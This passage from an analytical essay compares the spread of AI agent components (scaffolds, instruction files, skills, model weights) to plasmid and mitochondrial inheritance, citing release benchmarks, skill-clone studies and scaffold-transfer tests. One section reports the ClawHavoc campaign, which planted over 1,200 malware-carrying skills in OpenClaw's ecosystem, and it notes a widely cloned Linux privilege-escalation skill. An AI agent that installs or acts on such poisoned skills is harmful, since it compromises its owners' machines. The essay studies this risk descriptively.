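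Some of the accumulated text may have no effect. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a version of OpenClaw that, by default, cut off each workspace file at 20,000 characters when loading it. Text beyond the limit is still copied with the file, but the model never receives it.

### How scaffolds spread

Scaffolds spread as ordinary software does. People install them, update them and fork them. Alibaba, for example, built Qwen Code, a coding agent for its Qwen models, from a fork of Google's Gemini CLI. Updating is the unusual part, because it happens so often and usually without a decision by the user. Most coding agents that run in a terminal update themselves or press the user to do it, according to Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*. They counted the releases of five open-source scaffolds between March 2025 and February 2026, and of two established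 programming tools for comparison:

| Project | Releases per week | Commits per release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| Codex | 12.4 | 7.4 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.3 | 14.3 |
| Qwen Code | 10.0 | 13.8 |
| OpenHands CLI | 1.5 | 13.4 |
| VS Code (comparison) | 0.8 | 421.4 |
| GitHub CLI (comparison) | 0.6 | 52.2 |

VS Code's developers made more commits per day than any scaffold's developers, but they bundled hundreds into each release. The scaffold counts also appear to include many trial builds. Qwen Code had 288 releases, but only 35 were left for testing after the researchers excluded nightly and other pre-release builds and some early versions. Those 35 still average more than one a week.

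Weights change far more slowly than scaffolds. A scaffold with Codex's release rate would go through about 750 releases in the 14 months that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available.

### One model in 35 releases of Qwen Code

Ben Sghaier and colleagues then tested whether all this activity makes agents better. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, on their own server so that no vendor could change its weights. The 50 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A human engineer would need under 15 minutes for each of the 20 easy tasks, up to an hour for the 25 medium ones and up to four hours for the 5 hard ones. The agent had ten minutes for each task and succeeded if its fix passed all the project's tests. Each release tried every task twice, for a total of 3,500 runs.

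The success rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend. Its rank correlation with release order was 0.208 (p = 0.231), where 1 would mean that every release beat the one before. The best result, 39%, came from one of the earliest releases, and the worst was 23%.

Average token use per task rose 71%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest, and its correlation with release order was 0.743 (p < 0.0001). The text sent to the model at the start of a task grew by about 8%, mostly because instructions and tool descriptions got longer. Agents in later releases also exchanged 18% more messages with the model. The scaffold resends the whole conversation each time, so token use grows faster than the number of messages.

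A single update could have large effects. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after version 0.1.4 and used 52% more tokens, while the success rate stayed at 26%. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the results of tool calls reach the model. Version 0.3.0 used 131% more tokens than the version before it, but its success rate rose from 26% to 33%.

The scaffold could have improved slowly, by a few percentage points, without producing a significant trend. The two attempts at a task had the same outcome 87.7% of the time, which implies that chance alone would typically shift a release's score by about 2.5 percentage points. The gap between 23% and 39% is wider than chance would usually produce, so some releases probably were better than others.

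The experiment also used only one scaffold and one model. It shows that scaffold updates can change an agent's cost and behaviour while the weights stay fixed, but the sizes of the effects may differ with other scaffolds or models.

### Why more tokens did not bring more success

Selection may have favoured something the benchmark doesn't measure, since fixing Python bugs is only part of what people want from a coding agent. Version 0.3.0, for example, added a translated interface and a new format for exchanging data with other programs, neither of which helps to fix a bug. The developers may also have been tuning Qwen Code for newer models, in which case a test with one fixed model would hide some of the benefit. Releases with a larger share of work on new features did have higher success rates and also used more tokens.

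But as with the licences on Hugging Face, changes that developers choose to make are not in themselves evidence of selection. Ben Sghaier and colleagues have no figures on how many people used each release, so they can't show that the new features attracted users.

Scaffolds may also change without selection. When most users update automatically, a new release replaces the old one whether it is better or worse. A few users go back to an older version, and anyone can switch to a different scaffold, so selection may be stronger between projects than between releases of the same project.

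However, such a steady rise in token use suggests a bias towards adding things rather than aimless change. As with instruction files, a developer can easily add a tool or a special case, but has to know what it was for to remove it safely. Consistent with this, releases with more commits and more contributors tended to use more tokens, and token use tended to fall when developers deleted more code.

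Poor quality control is the best documented of the three explanations. Qwen Code has more than 300 automated tests, but none in its public repository measures how many tasks the agent completes or how many tokens it uses, though the developers may have private tests that do. Every increase in token use that the researchers traced came from a change that had passed all the checks. Developers can't reject a change for using more tokens if they never see the increase.

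Users are a poor substitute for those tests. Ben Sghaier and colleagues say that people who notice an agent getting worse after an update usually blame the model. If the fault is actually in the system prompt or scaffold, switching models won't remove it.

The last two explanations work well together. Developers add more than they remove, and without measurements nothing stops the expensive additions from staying. That is the likeliest account of the rise in token use, but the experiment alone can't rule out selection for features. The explanations do make different predictions:

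| Explanation | Prediction | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for something else | Users who can choose prefer releases with certain strengths outside the benchmark | Number of users who choose and keep each release, with tests on other tasks and newer models |
| Change without selection | Better and worse releases spread equally well | The same user figures, and records of which changes developers rejected or reversed, and why |
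| Poor quality control | Developers reject costly changes once they can see the cost | A trial that shows developers the success rate and token use for a random half of proposed changes |

Researchers could also run replays like Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's, removing one addition at a time from the latest release and comparing the same tasks with and without it, on both old and new models. If most additions made no difference to any task that users care about, it would be hard to argue that they were selected for hidden benefits. Download counts for each version would be easier to collect, but useful only if they separated automatic updates from deliberate choices.

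## Tools and skills, and the comparison with plasmids

Most scaffold updates reach users automatically, but somebody usually has to choose and install a skill. A file called SKILL.md contains the skill's name, a short description and the instructions. An owner who likes a skill in one agent can copy the skill's folder to another agent.

Bacteria exchange small pieces of DNA, called plasmids, in a similar way. Biologists have worked out when a plasmid can spread even though it harms the bacteria that carry it. Their calculation treats the plasmid's own copying separately from the success of its host, and a calculation for skills must do the same.

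### What plasmids are

A plasmid is a piece of DNA, usually a small circle, that sits in a bacterium apart from the chromosome. Dewan and Uecker (2023), in *A mathematician's guide to plasmids*, explain that it replicates independently of the chromosome and often exists in several copies per cell. When the cell divides, its daughters usually inherit some of these copies (vertical transmission). Some plasmids can also pass from one living cell to another (horizontal transmission). The best-studied route is conjugation, in which two cells make contact and one passes a copy to the other.

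Some of a plasmid's genes only help the plasmid replicate, stay in the cell or transfer. Others change what the cell can do, and the best known of these make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The simplest plasmids have no genes that are useful to the cell, and Dewan and Uecker write that they "do nothing but hang around in the cell".

Many plasmids can't transfer themselves. Some can move only if another plasmid in the same cell provides the machinery, and the traditional estimate is that about half of all plasmids can't move between cells at all. Recent results suggest that many of these can move with help.

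A bacterium with a plasmid is therefore one interactor with at least two replicators. An antibiotic that kills cells that lack a resistance plasmid benefits both the plasmid and the chromosome of each surviving cell, but when the plasmid passes to a neighbouring cell, only the plasmid is copied.

### When a harmful plasmid spreads

Carrying a plasmid takes energy and materials, so cells with one often grow more slowly. Cells also lose plasmids by accident when they divide. If a cell has *n* copies and each goes to either daughter at random, the chance that one daughter gets none is 2^(1−n), or 1 in 2 for two copies and 1 in 512 for ten.

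Frank Stewart and Bruce Levin showed in 1977 that a plasmid can spread despite both of these losses. Hernández-Beltrán, San Millán and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematical Models of Plasmid Population Dynamics*, call their result the Stewart–Levin criterion. If a few cells with the plasmid enter a population without it, the plasmid spreads when

γF > cψ + τ

The left side is the rate at which each cell with the plasmid passes it on. F is the density of plasmid-free cells, and γ measures how readily the plasmid transfers when cells meet. On the right, ψ is the growth rate of plasmid-free cells, c is the fraction by which the plasmid reduces that rate, and τ is the rate at which cells lose the plasmid.

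The condition follows from adding up gains and losses. In a population of steady size, plasmid-free cells die or wash away as fast as they grow. Cells with the plasmid die or wash away at the same rate, but their growth rate is lower by cψ. They also lose the plasmid at rate τ and convert other cells at rate γF. Their number therefore changes at a per-cell rate of γF − cψ − τ, which is positive exactly when the condition holds.

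*Nasty Viruses, Costly Plasmids, Population Dynamics* (2010) gives a numerical example in which bacteria live in a vessel with a constant flow of liquid and grow at 0.2 per hour to keep up with it. The plasmid reduces growth by 5%, and cells lose it at 0.001 per hour. The right side of the condition is then 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.001 = 0.011 per hour. With 100 million plasmid-free cells per millilitre, γ must be above 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. In simulations, a plasmid that reduced growth came to dominate the population when γ was 10⁻⁹ and died out when γ was 10⁻¹¹.

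A plasmid that harms its host can still meet the condition and spread if, like a cold virus, it infects new hosts faster than it loses old ones. A plasmid that helps its host has a negative c, so it can spread without horizontal transfer if cells rarely lose it.

Laboratory experiments support this. In *Persistence and reversal of plasmid-mediated antibiotic resistance*, cells with a plasmid that lowered their fitness disappeared within two weeks when the plasmid couldn't transfer, and soon dominated the population when it could. Plasmids can also evolve to transfer more even when this harms their host. *The evolution of infectious transmission promotes the persistence of mcr-1 plasmids* describes a single-letter DNA mutation that raised a plasmid's transfer rate about 1,600-fold. The mutation slowed the host's growth, but the plasmid persisted better than before.

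### How costly plasmids persist

A plasmid's harm to its host can shrink over time. In *Rapid compensatory evolution promotes the survival of conjugative plasmids*, Harrison, Dytham and colleagues (2016) describe bacteria that quickly acquired mutations in one of their own regulatory systems. The mutations eliminated the harm, and a simulation showed that such mutations can prevent the plasmid's loss. Because they were in the bacteria's own genes, they would not move with the plasmid to another cell. *Mobile Compensatory Mutations Promote Plasmid Survival* examines compensatory mutations on the plasmid itself, which do move with it.

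Some plasmids also have an "addiction" system, a pair of genes for a long-lasting toxin and a short-lived antitoxin. A cell with the plasmid keeps making both, so the toxin doesn't harm it. If a daughter cell fails to inherit the plasmid, its antitoxin soon breaks down and the remaining toxin kills it. This helps the cells that keep the plasmid only by removing competitors that would have outgrown them. It doesn't always work. The plasmid with the 1,600-fold mutation already had what looked like two of these systems, but it persisted poorly until its transfer rate rose.

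Useful plasmids have a different problem, known as the plasmid paradox. A useful gene can move from the plasmid to the chromosome, which gives cells the benefit without the burden of carrying the plasmid. Bergstrom, Lipsitch and Levin (2000) proposed an explanation for why plasmids persist anyway in *Natural selection, infectious transfer, and the existence conditions for bacterial plasmids*. In their model, as Hernández-Beltrán and colleagues describe it, useful genes alone are not enough to sustain a plasmid indefinitely. It lasts by repeatedly moving into bacterial strains that are already doing well for other reasons.

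Part of the paradox may come from how biologists measure a plasmid's burden on its host. *Rethinking the plasmid paradox* (Androsiuk and Tal, 2026) argues that a plasmid slows a cell's division only if it burdens whichever process is the bottleneck. If the cell is waiting to finish its outer membrane, for example, some extra work elsewhere doesn't delay division.

### How many skills are copies

Public collections of skills appeared in late 2025. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* that one collection, SkillsMP, had grown fourfold in six months to more than two million listings. The listings are published files, and many may have no users.

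Tools are harder to count. Some are built into a scaffold and spread with it. Others are separate programs that connect to agents through a shared standard, such as the Model Context Protocol, and owners add them one at a time, much as they add skills. Most available measurements are of skills.

Zhu and colleagues looked for copies among 137,470 skills from SkillsMP. Their program compared the descriptions, instructions and code of two skills and estimated the probability that they were clones, meaning exact or modified copies. With a strict cut-off, 66.8% of the skills had at least one clone. There were 1.06 million pairs of clones, and in 95.3% of them the two skills belonged to different authors.

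Most of the clones were not exact copies. One author copied a skill for making animated GIFs and added a single line to its 17,056-character file. Another added about 2,700 characters to a spreadsheet skill, including an instruction to read a different skill first. Exact duplicates made up 14.6% of the collection.

Zarzycki's census of instruction files found far less copying. Only 1.0% of repositories had a near-duplicate of another owner's file. The two studies measured similarity differently, but the large gap makes sense because a skill for editing spreadsheets is useful to anyone with spreadsheets.

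The figure of 66.8% probably overstates copying, because two people can write similar skills independently. False matches may also be common. The program scored about 5 billion pairs, so if it wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 10,000, it would report 500,000 false clones, nearly half the total. Zhu and colleagues tested it on sets of 300 and 450 pairs, which are too small to rule out an error rate that low. The exact duplicates are firmer evidence of copying, since two people wouldn't write the same 17,000 characters by chance.

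The estimate that the collection contains 56,043 distinct skills is weaker still, because it counts all skills connected by a chain of clones as one. The largest such group contains 61,651 skills, or 45% of the collection, and skills at opposite ends of a long chain may have little in common.

Aggregator accounts also republish other people's skills in bulk, often under new names. This explains only part of the copying, because even without the ten accounts that published the most skills, 56.1% of skills still had a clone. When a skill has been republished in bulk, its number of copies may reflect an aggregator's habits rather than the skill's merits.

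Zhu and colleagues also compared skills that shared a name. In the 8,405 families with at least three members, 67% of skills had a higher-quality variant, meaning one that was at least as good on length, number of code blocks and coverage of instructions in ordinary language, and better on at least one of them. These criteria measure completeness, and a more complete skill may not work better. In *SkillsBench*, a set of tests that compares agents with and without skills, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that focused skills with no more than three modules did better than larger bundles.

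Even if the longer variants were better, their shorter relatives could stay listed indefinitely because keeping a file online costs almost nothing. The 67% is therefore weak evidence of which versions people install.

The whole skill may not always be the replicator. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillTrace* that someone may keep a skill's script and rewrite everything else, or keep its sequence of steps but replace the wording and code. In the first case, the script is the replicator. Plasmids raise the same difficulty because they can fuse, split and exchange segments with other DNA.

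### How people revise skills

*How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) followed 84,200 skills on GitHub through 750,898 commits. Of these skills, 58.5% had fewer than five revisions after their creation, and 4% had more than 20. Revisions tended to come in bursts, with 83.1% made within a week of the previous one. The study included only skills with more than three commits, so the typical skill on GitHub changes less than these figures suggest.

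To find out why people revise skills, Huang and colleagues had a language model label the changes to 5,628 heavily revised skills. Its labels for motives matched human labels 84% of the time. About half of the changes improved a skill that already worked. The most common specific motives were making a skill more complete (15.6% of changes), improving its background knowledge (9.8%) and making it easier to retrieve (9.4%).

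Retrieval matters because most scaffolds don't load every skill in full. They show the model a list of names and descriptions, and the model opens a skill when its description seems to fit the task. In one revision, the developer of a design skill added words about visualization to its description so that agents would use it for visualization requests too.

Such an edit can increase a skill's use without improving its instructions. It only loosely resembles the mutation that raised a plasmid's transfer rate, because opening a skill doesn't copy it. The edit helps the skill spread only if owners keep or share the skills their agents use most. None of these studies measured whether owners do this.

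Edits to skills don't always achieve their purpose. Huang and colleagues ran two security scanners on skills before and after 876 commits intended to improve security. One scanner found fewer serious warnings in 15.2% of cases and more in 12.5%, while the other found fewer in 10.8% and more in 7.3%. The scanners may miss real improvements, but a developer who relied on them would usually see no change in the number of serious warnings.

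Skills also seem to grow less than instruction files do. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and last versions of 2,608 revised skills. The last version was longer in 60% of cases and shorter in 24%, and the median change was an increase of 18 words. In Chakrabarti's study, the number of instructions in instruction files more than tripled. But half of the skills had been revised at most twice, so their shorter histories may explain some of the difference.

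### What skills do for agents

A skill that helps its agent corresponds to a plasmid that raises its host's fitness. Li and colleagues measured the effect of skills on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of model and scaffold. Skills selected by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Skills the agents wrote for themselves lowered the success rate in all three combinations that the researchers tried.

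These gains are probably larger than most owners would see, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Wang and colleagues mention another benchmark in which skills barely changed the success rate.

The gains were also smaller for software engineering (11.6 points) than for natural science (28.8 points). Li and colleagues suggest that models' training already covers programming more thoroughly. If so, skills have a version of the plasmid paradox, because a separate skill becomes redundant when a developer trains its content into the weights or an owner pastes it into AGENTS.md.

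A skill can also outlast the model it first ran with, just as a plasmid can move to a more successful strain. Wang and colleagues tested successive generations of several model families and found that older and newer models benefited about equally from additions to a skill. An owner who replaces a model can therefore move the skill to the new one and expect it to remain useful.

The main experiment measured how a single revision to a skill changes models' answers. The researchers took rules that developers had added to real skills, such as an instruction to run a particular command, and wrote requests that called for each rule. Sixteen open models answered each request five times with the old version of the skill and five times with the new one. The new version raised the share of answers that followed the rule by 41 percentage points on average.

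The researchers then gave 80 tasks to four agents that could run commands and edit files. The agents took the required action in about 48% of runs with the old version and about 70% with the new one. People judged the results from three of the agents without knowing which version each agent had used. The share they marked correct was 10 percentage points higher with the new version.

The benefit was smaller under realistic conditions. When agents had to decide whether to open the skill, the increase in required actions fell from 23 points to 12. The tests also used only requests that needed the new rule. In a sample of later commits related to these skills, Wang and colleagues estimated that only 25% needed it. If the rule makes no difference to the other 75%, the average gain falls from 23 points to about 6, even when the skill is already open.

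Revising a skill changed the average number of tokens per task by between −2.3% and +3.0%, which could be chance. The change was small because the agents took fewer steps, which offset the longer text. Including the skill's full text in the prompt had a much larger effect, with agents using between 37% and 57% more tokens than when the prompt had only its name and description.

Opening skills only when needed reduces this burden, much as the bacteria's own mutations reduced the burden of their plasmid. In both cases the change is in the host, so the burden returns when a skill moves to a scaffold without this feature. Shortening the skill's text is more like a compensatory mutation on the plasmid, because anyone who copies the skill gets the shorter text too.

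Androsiuk and Tal argue that plasmids do little harm until they run into a bottleneck, and a skill's length may also do little harm until space runs short. In single answers, Wang and colleagues found that the benefit of a new rule fell from 42 points to 27 when the skill filled three-quarters of the model's context window. Below that, length alone made little difference, though the owner still pays for the extra tokens.

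### A harmful skill that spreads

Suppose that a few agents have a skill that makes them slightly worse. For every 100 agents with the skill, owners copy it to 10 other agents each month, which is a copying rate of 0.10. Because the agents perform worse, their number grows more slowly than that of other agents, by 0.05 a month. Owners also notice the problem in some cases and delete the skill, at a rate of 0.02. The net rate of spread is

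0.10 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03

The skill spreads by 3% a month, or about 43% in a year, although every agent would be better off without it. If owners copied it at a rate of 0.06 a month instead of 0.10, it would decline by 1% a month. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured them for a real skill.

The spread slows as the skill becomes common, because fewer agents are left without it. If *p* is the share of agents that have the skill and the total number of agents stays the same, the share stops growing when

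(0.10 − 0.05) × (1 − p) = 0.02

which gives a p of 0.6. The skill would end up in 60% of agents.

A useful skill could spread just as fast at the start. Suppose nobody copies it from agent to agent, but owners more often duplicate the agents that have it, which adds 0.05 a month. With the same deletion rate of 0.02, this skill also spreads at 0.03 a month. So we can't tell from a skill's growth whether it is good for agents. To find out, someone has to compare agents with and without the skill, as Li and colleagues did.

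Improving the scaffold can make matters worse by helping the harmful skill spread. If opening skills only when needed halved the skill's burden on each agent to 0.025, its net rate would rise to 0.055, and it would spread by about 90% in a year. Each agent with the skill would be harmed less, but more agents would have it.

In January 2026, a campaign called ClawHavoc introduced more than 1,200 malicious skills into OpenClaw's ecosystem. Zhu and colleagues found 22 skills in their collection, published by three accounts, that installed the campaign's malware. Many had clones under other names, but these were usually harmless versions of the same skill, and only three clone links preserved the malware. The attackers seem to have relied on uploading many skills rather than on users copying them from one another.

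### Where the comparison with plasmids fails

People can read a skill's description, try the skill and reject it if the agent gets worse, while a bacterium can't assess what a plasmid will do. Some bacteria have an immune system, CRISPR, that blocks plasmids they have met before. In the simulations in *Nasty Viruses, Costly Plasmids, Population Dynamics*, cells with this immunity took over when the plasmid was harmful, even though they grew more slowly than ordinary cells, but died out when it was beneficial. An agent's owner who blocks all outside skills may similarly miss useful ones, but most owners can decide case by case.

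Skills also rarely transfer themselves. A person or an installer program usually copies them, so the typical skill is closer to a plasmid that can't move without help. None of the studies of clones and revisions reports a skill that installs itself elsewhere. Addiction systems are rare or absent too. The closest example in these studies is the spreadsheet skill, which includes an instruction to read another skill first. Deleting the second skill would break that instruction, so an owner has a small reason to keep the second skill.

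The mathematics of plasmid transfer applies only partly to skills. A plasmid's transfer rate depends on contact between cells with and without it, so it can't spread if no cell carries it. A skill with no users can still spread from a registry, a public site that lists skills for download. The copying rate of 0.10 in the example therefore assumes that new installations rise in proportion to existing ones. That may hold when people recommend skills to each other or when a registry puts popular ones first, but it would not hold when an aggregator republishes thousands of skills at once.

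A registry can also delete a skill from its listings for everyone at once, which nobody can do to a plasmid. Deletion works less well when other authors have already made copies. One skill in the study by Zhu and colleagues, for gaining administrator rights on Linux computers, had 22 clones, 21 of them by other authors. Removing the original would leave the clones in place, along with any copies owners had already installed.

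### The copying schedules of the four parts

The main similarity with plasmids is that a skill's copying schedule differs from that of the agent around it. The other three parts have schedules of their own:

| Part | Who copies it | How often it changes | How exact the copies are | What leads to copying or removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The vendor, or anyone if the weights are open | Vendors retire closed models after about one to two and a half years | Exact, unless someone fine-tunes, merges or distils them | Total demand and the vendor's plans for closed models; individual choices for open ones |
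| System prompt | Owners, template writers, and people who clone or fork a project | Median of one to three days between edits to coding agents' instruction files | Exact in clones and templates, looser when someone rewrites the text | The needs of a project, or the popularity of the project or scaffold that includes the text |
| Scaffold | Its developers, mostly through automatic updates | From 1.5 to 18 releases a week in five open-source projects | Exact within a release, modified in forks | The developers' release decisions; users' choices between projects |
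| Tools and skills | Owners, other authors and aggregator accounts; the scaffold's developers for built-in tools | Revisions to skills come in bursts, usually less than a week apart, and many skills never change | Some skills are exact duplicates, but most clones are modified | Expected usefulness, how easily people find the skill, and deletion by owners or registries |

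## Parts inherited together, and the comparison with organelle genomes

A skill can be added to an agent without changing anything else, but a model and a scaffold often arrive together. Someone who installs Claude Code, for example, gets a closed-source scaffold built for Anthropic's own models. When two parts enter new agents by the same route, whatever spreads one also spreads the other. Mitochondria show what can happen when an organism inherits its parts by different routes.

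### Why some plants stop making pollen

Mitochondria are the compartments of a cell that release energy from food. They descend from free-living organisms and still have a small genome of their own, separate from the chromosomes in the cell's nucleus. Nuclear genes come from both parents, but mitochondrial genes usually come only from the mother. *Inheritance through the cytoplasm*, a review by Camus, Alexander-Lawrie and colleagues (2022), covers the main exceptions. In bananas, for instance, mitochondria come from the father, and in baker's yeast they come from both parents.

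Most flowering plants are hermaphrodites, which make both seeds and pollen. Pollen carries a plant's nuclear genes to the seeds of other plants, but usually not its mitochondrial genes. Some mitochondrial mutations stop a plant from making working pollen, which makes it female. Biologists call this cytoplasmic male sterility, after the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus.

Suppose that an ordinary plant makes 100 seeds and that no plant fertilises itself. Every seed has one mother and one father, so the average plant also fathers 100 seeds. A plant that makes no pollen has more energy for seeds and makes 110. A nuclear variant present in one copy gets into half of a plant's offspring:

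| | Ordinary plant | Plant without pollen |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds it makes | 100 | 110 |
| Seeds it fathers | 100 | 0 |
| Offspring with its mitochondrial variant | 100 | 110 |
| Offspring with its nuclear variant | 50 + 50 = 100 | 55 |

A mitochondrial variant that stops pollen therefore gains 10%, while a nuclear variant with the same effect loses 45%. If *k* is the plant's seed output divided by that of an ordinary plant, the mitochondrial variant spreads when *k* > 1. The nuclear variant spreads only when *k*/2 > 1, so it must more than double seed output.

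Cosmides and Tooby (1981), in *Cytoplasmic Inheritance and Intragenomic Conflict*, used this difference to explain why male sterility is so common. They cited a 1972 review that found male sterility inherited through mitochondria or other parts of the cytoplasm in 140 plant species. In most known cases, the only seriously defective cells are in the anthers, the parts of the flower that make pollen. They argued that such a precise defect looks like an adaptation of the cytoplasmic genes rather than general ill health.

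Counting seeds measures *k* only roughly, because some seeds do better than others. Richards, Jones and Kaye (2026), in *Maternal sex influences seed dormancy in a gynodioecious species*, studied an Oregon wildflower in which females make up between 7% and 75% of a population. Females produce more seeds and lose fewer to predators. But when the researchers nicked the seed coats to help the seeds germinate, hermaphrodites' seeds were about 33% more likely to germinate than females' seeds. The females' seeds were just as viable, so they may only have been slower to germinate.

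### Restorer genes

When a mitochondrial variant stops a plant from making pollen, the plant's nuclear genes can be passed on only through the seeds it bears. A nuclear variant that restores pollen production can again be passed on through pollen too, so in the example it would reach about 100 offspring instead of 55. The advantage grows as females become common, because fewer plants are left to father all the seeds. If half the plants are female, each hermaphrodite fathers an average of 210 seeds, and the nuclear variant reaches 155 offspring, 50 through the seeds the plant bears and 105 through its pollen.

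Biologists have found many of these variants, which they call restorer genes. According to Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Chicken or egg?*, most restorer genes encode proteins that bind to RNA, and they can block the sterility gene's effect at several stages. The commentary weighs two accounts of their origin. In the "arms race" account, sterility genes and restorers evolve in response to each other. In the "pre-adaptation" account, the nuclear genes could already suppress sterility before it appeared.

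If the sterility gene and its restorer both spread to every plant, all the plants make pollen and the conflict is completely hidden. The sterility reappears when someone crosses them with plants that lack the restorer. *Silene, a versatile model system* explains that for females and hermaphrodites to coexist in the long run, restorers must somehow reduce the fitness of the plants that carry them, because otherwise every plant would end up with one.

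Some biologists expected the rest of the genome to suppress any gene that acted against it. Egbert Leigh called this a "parliament of the genes" in 1977. Cosmides and Tooby replied that a suppressing mutation needn't exist for every harmful one, and that some genes have far more influence over development than others.

### The shared-route rule

Cosmides and Tooby divided the genome into sets of genes that replicate together and called each set a coreplicon. All the genes in a coreplicon gain from the same traits because they reach the next generation by the same route. Co-replicators, despite the similar name, are nearly the opposite, because they are copied by separate processes. In general, parts that reach the next generation by different routes can conflict.

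Genes inherited by different routes often don't conflict. Mitochondrial and nuclear genes both gain when a cell has enough energy, and they conflict only over traits that help transmission by one route at the expense of the other. Wade and Drown (2016), in *Nuclear–mitochondrial epistasis*, modelled one nuclear gene and one mitochondrial gene and found that cooperation evolved under a wider range of conditions than conflict. Mating between siblings further narrowed the conditions under which conflict evolved.

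*Unholy marriages and eternal triangles* distinguishes competition, which is between things of the same kind, such as two mitochondrial genomes, from conflict, which is between sets of genes with different transmission rules. A model and a scaffold don't compete for the same place in an agent, but a change that gets one of them copied more can get the other copied less.

In some conifers, mitochondria are inherited through pollen, so the rule predicts that a mitochondrial variant should gain from stopping seed production rather than pollen production. Biologists have found conifers with female sterility, but *Paternal Inheritance of Mitochondrial DNA May Lead to Dioecy in Conifers* notes that nobody has studied whether genes outside the nucleus cause the sterility.

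Another prediction is that mitochondrial variants can persist even if they harm males, since males don't usually pass on mitochondria. Biologists call this the mother's curse. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, describe a mutation behind an eye disease that mostly affects men. A woman took it from France to Quebec in the 17th century, and it spread among her descendants. The evidence in animals is mixed, however. *Mother's Curse effects on lifespan and aging* lists several studies that found no greater harm to males, though restorer genes could be masking some of the harm.

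### Measuring linkage

Linkage is the tendency of particular variants of two parts to occur together more often than chance would pair them. Suppose that agents use either model A or model B, and either scaffold x or scaffold y. If p(Ax) is the share of agents with model A and scaffold x, and so on for the other pairs, then

D = p(Ax)p(By) − p(Ay)p(Bx)

For example, out of 100 agents, 40 might have A with x, 40 B with y, 10 A with y, and 10 B with x. D is then 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. If there were 25 agents of each kind, D would be 0. D reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the agents have A with x and the other half have B with y. A negative D means that A tends to occur with y.

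Wade and Drown define linkage as the frequency of a pair minus the frequency expected by chance, p(Ax) − p(A)p(x). In the example, half the agents have model A and half have scaffold x, so this formula gives the same answer, D = 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

D measures how strongly parts are associated, but not why. A vendor may ship them as a bundle, or owners may try many combinations and keep those that work. Wade and Drown's equations describe the second process in genes. Even if D starts at zero, selection creates an association between nuclear and mitochondrial variants when a nuclear variant's effect depends on which mitochondrial variant is present.

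Re-pairing reduces linkage. If a fraction *r* of owners replace their scaffold each month, choosing at random in proportion to each scaffold's popularity, D is multiplied by (1 − *r*) each month. With *r* at 10%, D would fall from 0.15 to about 0.04 in a year. Plants re-pair their genomes much faster. Half of each seed's nuclear genes come from a father whose mitochondria it doesn't inherit, so with random mating and no selection, D halves every generation.

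While D is above zero, anything that makes model A more common also tends to make scaffold x more common, even if x does nothing useful.

### When one vendor ships both parts

A vendor that ships a model and a scaffold together links their copying. Every new user of the product installs the scaffold and adds to demand for the model, so both gain from any change that attracts users. If the model has few users elsewhere, its performance in other scaffolds hardly affects its spread, just as pollen failure does not reduce the transmission of a mitochondrial gene.

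The benefit of tuning a model to one scaffold therefore depends on where people use it. Suppose that some extra training raises a model's success rate by 5 percentage points in its vendor's scaffold and lowers it by 10 points in all others. If *s* is the share of its use in the vendor's scaffold, the average change in points is

5s − 10(1 − s)

which is positive when *s* is above two-thirds. If demand follows average success, the training helps a model that people mostly use in the vendor's product and hurts one that people mostly use elsewhere. These numbers are invented, but *k* for plants works the same way, because each calculation weights an effect by the route it affects.

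Developers whose models run in many scaffolds would then have reason to avoid tying them to one scaffold, and at least one developer tries to. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training data with varied environments, tool descriptions and message formats, intended to make the model work across scaffolds. Its developers report that performance held up well when they changed the scaffold.

### Models tuned on one scaffold's records

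Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, measured the effect of moving a fine-tuned model to another scaffold. Developers often fine-tune open models on records of agents solving programming tasks, and most of the public records come from one scaffold, OpenHands. The researchers studied four models fine-tuned for programming, two on OpenHands records and two on other data, along with their two base models.

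To run these models in Claude Code, the researchers built a program that intercepts the scaffold's requests, translates them and sends them to a different model. The scaffold itself stays unchanged. Each model had one attempt at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in each scaffold, with a limit of 100 turns. The simplest scaffold, mini-swe-agent, has about 100 lines of code and lets the model do nothing but run shell commands. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

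| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 8.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 37.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 26.4 | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 15.6 | 50.8 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 14.0 | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 20.4 | 46.0 | 35.8 |

The Nebius model, trained on OpenHands records, lost 29 points when it moved to mini-swe-agent. Two other models lost more, although other papers cite the Nebius loss as the largest. SWE-Lego lost 44 points in OpenCode, mostly because OpenCode couldn't read the format of the model's tool calls. Nex-N1 lost 35 points in mini-swe-agent, although its training data came in several formats.

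Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence, because each base model's scores varied less across scaffolds than those of the models made from it. This is true in percentage points, but the base models also had lower scores to begin with. Qwen3-32B's score was 72% lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands, a larger proportional drop than that of any model made from it. The other family supports the conclusion better, because its base model scored slightly higher in OpenCode than in OpenHands, while the Nebius model scored much lower.

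The tuned models' OpenHands scores also come from earlier reports, while the researchers ran the other three scaffolds themselves, so differences in set-up could account for some of the losses.

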